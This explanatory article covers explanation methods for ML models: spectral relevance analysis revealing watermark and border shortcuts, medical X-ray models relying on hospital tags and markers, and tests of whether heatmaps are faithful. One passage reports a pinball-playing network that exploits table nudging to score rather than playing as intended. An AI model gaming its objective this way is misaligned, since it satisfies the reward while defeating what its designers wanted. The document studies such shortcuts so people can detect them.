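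The deep network was far better at recognizing sheep, with an average precision of 74.04% compared with 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision would be 100% if a classifier ranked every picture of a sheep above every picture without one.) For horses, the scores were almost the same, 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. A developer comparing the horse scores would have had no reason to think that the two classifiers recognized horses differently.

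In the heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to Samek and Müller, the photographs were collected from Flickr by an automatic search, and the horse pictures there very often had copyright watermarks. Neither the benchmark's organizers nor its competitors noticed this for years.

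Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

Removing the tag shows that the classifier needed it to recognize that horse, but erasing part of a photograph could conceivably affect the classifier's output in other ways. Adding the tag to the car addresses this concern, because it produced the specific error expected from the heatmap with no horse in the picture. The researchers published few such examples, but they also divided all the horse test images by whether they had a tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share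 of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

Dividing up the test images gives weaker evidence than changing them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the images by whether they showed a show-jumping hurdle, both classifiers appeared to do better on images with hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier did use the hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees instead. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose seems to have helped the network. The accuracy figures alone could not distinguish the effect of the hurdle from the effect of the pose.

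The tag was fairly easy to find once someone looked at heatmaps. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. A shortcut is harder to find if it appears in fewer images or doesn't look odd in any single image.

### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

SpRAy sorts the heatmaps rather than the photographs because the model can give the same answer, for the same reason, to photographs that look very different. It works on one class at a time.

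1. **Compute the heatmaps.** LRP produces one for each image in the class.
2. **Shrink them to the same size.** Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance in each square, which turned every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. **Link the similar ones.** The program finds the k heatmaps closest to each heatmap, where k is the logarithm of the number of images (about 6 for 400 images). It links two heatmaps if either is among the other's k closest.
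4. **Count the groups.** The program calculates a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that indicate how many groups the links form.
5. **Inspect the groups.** A person looks at heatmaps and photographs from each group and works out what they have in common.

The fourth step gives the method its name, since the set of eigenvalues is called a spectrum. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with the number of links each heatmap has. The program finds the eigenvalues of L = D − W. If someone assigns a number vᵢ to each heatmap, then

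vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², added up over all linked pairs.

This is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. All heatmaps in a connected group must then share one number, but separate groups can have different numbers. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group.

Suppose there are six heatmaps, three with a bright corner and three with a bright horse, and each links to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real groups are rarely this separate. If one corner heatmap also links to one horse heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L to compare classes with different numbers of images.

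The eigenvalues also help a person decide which classes to inspect first. A low second eigenvalue means that the heatmaps nearly fall apart into separate groups, so the classifier may be using different rules for different images. When the researchers ranked the 20 PASCAL classes this way for the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The horse heatmaps formed four groups:

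- the horse and its rider
- the tag on upright photographs
- hurdles and other signs of show jumping
- the tag on wide photographs

The boat heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on water and often counted the boats themselves as evidence against "boat". It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it was mainly a test of SpRAy. As a control, they also sorted the original horse photographs and, separately, the deep network's heatmaps of them. In both cases, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag covers too few pixels to separate the photographs, and the deep network didn't use it.

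Because SpRAy includes every collected image, finding a rare fault depends less on which images a person picks. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays came from a portable scanner whose tag the model used, their heatmaps could form a group of their own. However, SpRAy compares heatmaps square by square, which is probably why the tagged photographs formed one group when upright and another when wide. Images whose tag could appear anywhere might not form a group at all. If a model used the same shortcut for every image, the heatmaps would form only one group, with no eigengap to draw attention to it, though any single heatmap might then reveal the shortcut.

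The eigenvalues also don't indicate which group shows horses and which shows tags, so a person has to label the groups and judge whether each one reflects a shortcut. By 2026, researchers were trying to automate more of this search.

### The border around the aeroplanes

SpRAy's new discovery was in the deep network, which had looked like the reliable one of the two classifiers. The network's heatmaps for aeroplane images fell into unusually distinct groups. In one small group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image instead of on the aeroplane.

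The researchers had added the edges themselves. The network accepts only square images, so they had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight usually has clear sky at the top and bottom, so the added edges were smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had previously looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. They had also measured how much relevance fell outside the objects, but the deep network's figure for aeroplanes was low.

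To confirm what the heatmaps suggested, they made the images square in other ways and compared the network's aeroplane scores with its scores for images padded with repeated pixels, the usual method.

| Way of making the image square | Effect on the score for real aeroplanes |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edges | Largest fall |
| One random colour at the edges | Smaller fall than with noise |
| Cropping to a square | Fall |
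| Mirroring the image at the edges | Fall |
| Sky blue at the edges | Small fall on average |

Any one of these changes would be hard to interpret alone, because cropping, for example, also removes part of the photograph and makes the aeroplane larger. Together, they suggest that the model relies on smooth, sky-coloured edges. With noise at the edges, the relevance there disappeared, while the heatmap in the middle of the image stayed almost the same.

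The researchers also tested pictures without aeroplanes. Smooth edges raised their aeroplane scores. The increase was larger for about 3,800 wide photographs, which needed extending at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which needed extending at the sides. This matched the heatmaps, where relevance was strongest at the top and bottom.

The network answered "aeroplane" mostly because of the aeroplane itself and only partly because of the border. Lapuschkin and colleagues still warn that the border could cause many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky. Anyone who searched the original photographs for artefacts would have found nothing, because the developers' software added the border later.

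### Pinball without flippers

Confirming that a model relies on something doesn't show whether it should. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game *Video Pinball*. It received the screen's pixels and chose an action every four frames, and training rewarded it for points. It scored higher than human players.

The heatmaps assigned no relevance at any point in the game to the flippers, which a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. They assigned relevance to the ball and to two scoring pipes near the top of the table. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network moved the ball only by nudging the table. It sent the ball through the right-hand pipe exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then sent it through the left-hand pipe repeatedly for more points. It never nudged hard or often enough to trigger the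 tilt penalty.

The researchers checked the heatmaps against the network's actions, which is less direct than their tests with the horses and aeroplanes. They could have run a stricter test by erasing the flippers from the screen and seeing whether the network played differently. But its recorded moves leave little doubt about how it scored.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the network is for. Nudging is legal in the game, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say that exploiting it is rational for a player who wants points. They add that a real machine would tilt after a few strong movements, and that an update to the game could make the strategy useless. The network is therefore acceptable to someone who wants the highest score in this version, but should be rejected by anyone who wants to control a physical pinball machine or find out whether the flippers on a new table are well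 placed.

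## What have explanations revealed about medical models that passed their tests?

Real models have relied on cues like the hospital tag in the X-ray example. In 2020, when laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, many research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and concluded that the models succeeded mostly because of differences between the collections the images came from. Explanations helped to show which differences the models used. But in most of the medical cases, researchers had found the fault or had good reason to suspect it before they looked at a heatmap.

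### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so developers typically took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same. Their positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers' figures and from websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which a single American hospital produced. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, then matches the diagnosis perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. Unlike in the earlier X-ray example, the test set contains no images for which relying on such a difference would give the wrong diagnosis.

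The researchers also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and a different period.

DeGrave's team trained a standard image network on each dataset, following published instructions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers had usually released instructions rather than trained models, and that the same instructions can produce a range of models. The team therefore trained hundreds of models with small variations. Its findings are about models built from those instructions, not the published models.

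Medical researchers usually report a model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 on held-back images from the dataset used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, a loss of roughly half the advantage over guessing. The Valencia dataset was no safer than the first.

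The researchers checked several other possible causes of this fall. Much simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The datasets also defined the disease differently. Images printed in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

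### What the explanations added

According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, the researchers already expected problems because of how developers had assembled the datasets. They used explanations to find out which shortcuts the models were using.

Their heatmaps came from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The baselines were X-rays without COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on an image, the corners of the picture, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely check any of these for signs of COVID-19. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after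 looking at many.

The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to redraw X-rays. One network learns to make negative X-rays look positive while a second learns to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. Another pair of networks does the same for making positive X-rays look negative. An image that is redrawn and then converted back must also roughly match the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

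The networks made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of COVID-19, to turn a negative image into a positive one. But they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers reliably switched their answers when given the redrawn images. This shows that they respond to some of the changes, but not which ones, because the redrawing alters the lungs and the markers together.

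Changing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. The researchers exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to almost even, but lowered the positive image's probability only from over 99.99% to about 98.8%. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

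Posture also affected the model's output. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the model's odds that the X-ray was positive from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These figures come from a handful of X-rays, so they show that the model can depend on markers and posture, but not how often it does.

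In this case, explanations confirmed a suspicion and made it specific. People could learn that the models did badly elsewhere without a heatmap, but few would have thought to test the height of the shoulders without one. The damage was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that hospitals likely used such models rarely or never in clinical care, although several had installed at least one, COVID-Net, possibly just for research.

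### Why a good score at another hospital can mislead

DeGrave and colleagues also claim that a model can do well on outside data for the wrong reasons, because the outside data can contain the same shortcut. For example, if COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a model that recognizes men will do better than chance on both. To test this, they trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. Both kinds of network did nearly as well on the other dataset as on their own, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher.

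Suppose two hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so that at each hospital 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of other patients have portable X-rays. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the type of scanner alone would be right 80% of the time at both hospitals. Testing at the second hospital therefore wouldn't reveal the flaw, as it would have for the tag model. The model would still be nearly useless to a doctor, because it gives the same answer for every patient with a portable X-ray.

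*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) discusses a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a tube. A model that detects tubes could score well wherever doctors use them, but in an emergency department it might miss the patients who need it most, because nobody has treated them yet.

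DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that about half of that performance disappeared on outside data and that shared shortcuts could explain some of the rest. They did not measure how much, so the conclusion is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

### Pneumonia and hip fractures

Zech and colleagues had found a similar fault two years earlier by testing across hospitals. They trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUC of 0.861. This worked because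 about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the others came from the NIH.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

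As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the model scored higher on data from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on data from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers varied the suspected cause and measured the effect.

The researchers made heatmaps for a separate network trained to identify the hospital, and these highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. But covering the token would have achieved little. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Other tests had already found the fault, and the heatmaps illustrated how a model could recognize a hospital.

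Training and deploying a model at a single hospital may not avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with 100% accuracy, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The departments used different manufacturers' scanners, and the emergency images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

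Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, also exposed a fault without using heatmaps. Their model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They paired each fracture image in the test set with a non-fracture image from a patient who was as similar as possible in other respects. On these pairs, a model can no longer use differences in the patient's age or the type of scanner to detect fractures, but it should still work if it relies on the bone itself.

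| How the researchers chose the non-fracture images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these plus scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than guessing. Someone who had matched patients only on age and sex, a common precaution, would have seen almost no change in the score and might have approved the model.

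The result doesn't apply to every fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used a detailed image of the hip joint alone and was trained on more fractures. There were also fewer variables for matching, which made the test easier.

Badgeley and colleagues say that a system working entirely by itself can benefit from using a patient's circumstances. This becomes a problem when a doctor combines the model's score with other evidence. If the score already reflects the patient's age and the doctor raises the estimate again because the patient is old, age is counted twice.

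### Ten COVID-19 models on British and Spanish patients

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on better data, with 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. Average AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on held-back images, from 0.65 to 0.78 at a separate hospital trust in Leeds, and from 0.59 to 0.71 at a hospital in Granada. All were well below the 0.99 of the models trained on mixed sources. Harder cases probably explain some of the difference, since the labels relied on laboratory tests and the data included patients whose lungs looked normal.

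When the researchers left patients with other kinds of pneumonia out of the Leeds test, the best model's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, so it had been confusing those illnesses with COVID-19. A heatmap probably wouldn't reveal this, because all these illnesses appear in the lungs and the highlighted area would look right either way. Harkness and colleagues used heatmaps to look for shortcuts, but only after the performance tests had shown where the models failed.

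Many developers also crop X-rays to the lungs, hoping to remove shortcuts. In the benchmark, the models still missed a larger share of cases in women than in men after this cropping.

### Models trained without labels

Each of these models learned from images labelled with a diagnosis. Developers increasingly start with a model trained on unlabelled data. This model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Developers then build classifiers for particular tasks on top of it.

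In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues examined unsupervised models with explanation methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation and found that Clever Hans behaviour was widespread. Explanations are well suited to finding it, because a model with no labelled task has no accuracy score that could fall at a new hospital and reveal the problem. The researchers warn that one flaw may affect every task that developers later build on the model. For example, if the model treats two X-rays as similar because they carry the same hospital's tag, classifiers for pneumonia, fractures and heart disease could all come to rely on that tag.

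Statistical tests can also search these lists of numbers for shortcuts, but individual tests are unreliable. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for chest X-ray models among others, compared 12 such tests on artificial data. When the data contained no shortcut, three tests still reported one. Requiring at least seven tests to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also missed a weak shortcut that only five tests detected.

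### Looking for shortcuts in the data

An audit can also begin before a model exists. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described G-AUDIT, a tool from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the researchers, Mathias Unberath, gave the example of a skin-cancer dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture and uses a different camera, so a model can learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer.

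Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain the method. For every recorded attribute A, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, G-AUDIT measures two things. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the X-ray example, a tag that matches the diagnosis 95% of the time has a utility of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tag that matches 63% of the time has a utility of 0.05.

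*Detectability* is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image alone. A model can't use the year an image was taken unless the year leaves a trace in the pixels. A network might also guess a patient's age by first recognizing the cancer. When the disease causes the image's appearance, the researchers therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign cases.

They applied this to 25,331 images of skin lesions.

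| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could recover each image's original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The original height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Audits that cover only age, sex and race would miss these proxies.

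To estimate how much harm a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with that utility to the images, trained a model, and tested it on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a real attribute is unlikely to reverse completely.

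Similar risks appeared in other kinds of data. In medical notes labelled for stigmatizing language, the clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than the patient's race or sex was in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated missing measurements, which can reflect what staff chose to test.

G-AUDIT automatically ranks attributes that a model might rely on, which reduces the need for someone to suspect the tag before checking it. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible marks that its developers had planted. But both versions check only recorded attributes, so the tag won't appear in the ranking unless someone has listed which X-rays carry it. A high ranking also doesn't mean that a particular model uses the attribute, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether using it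 would be wrong.

### Validation or explanation

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be required before a medical model is deployed. DeGrave and colleagues call them a prerequisite for clinical use. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn against requiring them and argue that careful validation serves patients better than current explanations. They object mainly to using explanations to reassure a doctor about the model's prediction for an individual patient. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there, so a bright patch over the lung could reflect a good reason or a bad one.

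The British benchmark supports Ghassemi and colleagues because changing the test patients revealed a confusion that a heatmap would probably have hidden. Carefully validated models can also reach hospitals. For *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024) collected scans from 12 Japanese emergency centres and deliberately included other lung diseases. Their two models had AUCs of 0.958 and 0.953 on 406 patients set aside for external testing, and four hospitals had installed the system.

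DeGrave and colleagues show that a model can score well on outside data for bad reasons, but not that explanations would catch what validation misses. Their own models did badly on outside data, so ordinary validation would have rejected them. Their explanations also only provided evidence against models. Requiring such a check is useful only if passing it is evidence that a model's reasons are sound, and the study doesn't show how strong the evidence from a clean set of heatmaps is.

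But validating a model at more hospitals won't necessarily show that it relies on the wrong feature. A model that detects chest tubes could pass at every hospital until someone tests untreated patients separately. Explanations can suggest such tests, which is probably their best use in medicine. For example, if heatmaps highlight the label on portable X-rays, developers can match patients by scanner, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and see whether the score holds. The result of that test counts even if the heatmap was wrong.

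Many hospitals have neither good explanations nor careful validation of the AI models they use. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,059 radiology AI devices cleared in the United States had registered prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records.

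## How can we tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that agreement with human judgement shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. A heatmap that highlights the lung reassures a radiologist, who would have looked there too, but a faulty explanation method can highlight the lung even when the model based its diagnosis on the hospital's tag in the image. The same problem arises with SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. Its developers presented it as an improvement because the result is less speckled and easier to read, but it isn't clear that a faithful heatmap should be smooth.

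We can test an explanation by erasing the parts it highlights and seeing whether the answer changes, but this test can miss features the model uses. A model that can rely on either a tag or a cloudy lung may give the same answer after losing one of them, so erasing the tag may wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. If a new model trained on images without tags does equally well, that shows the lung is sufficient, but the first model may not have used it.

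Researchers have therefore created situations in which they know at least part of the correct explanation in advance.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its heatmaps changed. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't show what the network learned. The researchers randomized the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the layers nearest the pixels, and repeated the test on smaller networks.

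| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Heatmap changes |
| GradCAM, a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer | Heatmap changes |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient that drops negative values on the way down | No visible change |
| Guided GradCAM, a combination of the previous two | No visible change |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Positive and negative scores get mixed up, but the object's outline remains |

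The last row shows why judging heatmaps by eye is risky. After several steps of scrambling, a viewer could still make out a bird in the integrated-gradients heatmap, although the scores no longer had any consistent relation to the original ones. The outline comes from the picture, because integrated gradients and similar methods multiply each pixel's gradient by something close to the pixel's own value. If the picture is a white digit on a black background, the background always scores zero and the digit always stands out. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the same product in ReLU networks that add no constants.

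In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps.

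Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which tends to score badly on the test. They prove that a method could get an excellent score by producing random noise, because two noisy pictures have almost nothing in common. A method can therefore score well either because it is sensitive to the weights or just because it is noisy, and gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise.

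Binder and colleagues also object that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. The network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the scrambled upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no version of g can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling. In tests that covered parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, they found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients.

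The second objection explains why a good heatmap might change only a little when the top layers are scrambled, but not why a heatmap would stay the same when every layer is random. Even that result may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a task in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture has a single object in the middle, the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both show that object. Failing the test is therefore a reason for suspicion, and passing it shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way.

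### Planting a known cause

A stricter test is to build a model that must use a particular feature and see whether the explanation finds it. If every lung image has a tag that matches its diagnosis, the model still doesn't have to use the tag, because it could use the lung instead. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, where a model could score well from the animal alone or from the background alone.

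They therefore made the original features useless for predicting the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species, paired species that are easy to confuse, and reassigned the labels at random with equal odds. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark, blurring, changing the brightness, shifting the hue or adding noise to part of the picture. A model that scores well on new images must be using the alteration.

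If sᵢ is the score that a heatmap gives to pixel i, the share that falls in the altered region F is

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|.

This should be close to 100%. For images without the alteration, the researchers counted the region where it would have been, since a model can legitimately base a "negative" answer on the missing watermark.

Of 100 models, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. On these, none of five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put close to 100% of its scores in the altered region. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features according to what each adds to different combinations of the others, did best with an average of 69%. A random heatmap would have put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image. Most methods found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. When the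 researchers made the alterations more visible, only SHAP improved consistently, and only for watermarks.

The 100% standard is demanding, because a person can notice a watermark without a perfect heatmap. SHAP's average corresponds to roughly three times as much relevance per pixel inside the region as outside, which might be enough for a person to notice. But nobody would have been looking for a slight shift in hue. The results also varied so much between alterations that a good result for one gives little assurance about another.

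Explanations of text did no better. The researchers again assigned labels at random, this time to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models reached 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using those words. Many people read a network's attention weights as an explanation, because the weights determine how much each word contributes when the network combines the words. The changed words got 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

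The researchers also tested models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. The selection must include everything the classifier uses, since the classifier sees nothing else. Most of these models chose the right words almost perfectly in the first experiment. But when only half of each review had informative articles, they often also selected uninformative ones from the other half. A reader would have been misled about which words mattered, even though the classifier had received all the selected words.

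Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before examining a real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that their explanation method finds it. A hospital could do this with artificial tags. But a dry run covers only features that someone has thought of. In *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Booth told MIT News that a network can probably use details people can't perceive, such as an image's resolution.

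We can also test explanations on a model whose structure reveals the correct one. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built thousands of models as sums of separate parts, so they could read off each part's contribution to the output. Where a part combined two features, such as log(x₁x₄), they compared the pair's total contribution instead of choosing a way to split it. SHAP did better than LIME and three other methods, but all five began to fail as the number of features grew and more of them interacted.

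### Two models, one sound and one not

For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, the most useful test of an explanation is whether it can distinguish a sound model from one that uses a shortcut. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair, with the same architecture, to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" For that question, one model's training pictures had red squares only to the left of the circle, so the model could ignore the circle and count all the red squares. The other model's pictures also had red squares elsewhere, so that shortcut failed.

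The shortcut model scored 100% on pictures like those it had trained on and 49% on the other kind. It scored 8% on questions that gave the colour and shape of two reference objects, but still scored 100% on questions that didn't involve position. Its behaviour therefore confirmed that it was ignoring position.

The explanation methods mostly failed to reveal this. MultiViz assigned about 44% of its relevance to the correct objects for both models. MultiSHAP, an extension of SHAP to pictures with text, assigned 69% to the correct objects for the shortcut model and 62% for the sound one, so a developer who trusted the higher figure would have chosen the wrong model. Two other methods give a single score for how much a model combines the picture with the question. On both, the sound model's scores fell as the number of reference objects in the question rose from one to three, although questions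 with more reference objects should require more combining.

Belsare and colleagues also penalize methods for highlighting red squares on the wrong side of the circle, since these squares don't affect the correct answer. This criterion is harder to accept, because a model that checks positions has to process those squares to rule them out. The comparison between the two models doesn't depend on this criterion, so it is the stronger evidence. But it comes from simple artificial pictures and one architecture, so the failure rates may differ for photographs.

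### Testing the claim itself

People who explain a heatmap usually add their own account of what the model is doing in the highlighted region. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for such claims about game-playing networks and found 46 in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

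The researchers then tested three claims of this kind with Toybox, a set of Atari games with an editable internal state. Moving an object within the game keeps the picture realistic. LIME and many other methods instead blur or grey out pixels, which produces pictures the game could never show, and these may confuse the network for unrelated reasons.

According to a well-known claim, networks playing *Breakout* learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. Heatmaps seem to support this because the tunnel lights up. If the claim were right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But it faded when researchers moved the bricks to the left and got brighter when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern, so the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its location. The researchers measured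 the heatmap and not where the network sent the ball, so the experiment removes the evidence for aiming but doesn't show that the network never aimed.

In heatmaps of a network playing *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the network's play to different degrees, so the score did matter, as the heatmaps suggested. But the score stayed about equally bright throughout. The correlations between the change in brightness and the change in points earned ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

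The third claim was that enemies get brighter on the heatmaps as they approach the player, which would suggest that the network tracks nearby threats. This looked true to people watching the game. But when the researchers measured it over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. The viewers had misread the heatmaps, and measuring the pattern would have been enough to show this.

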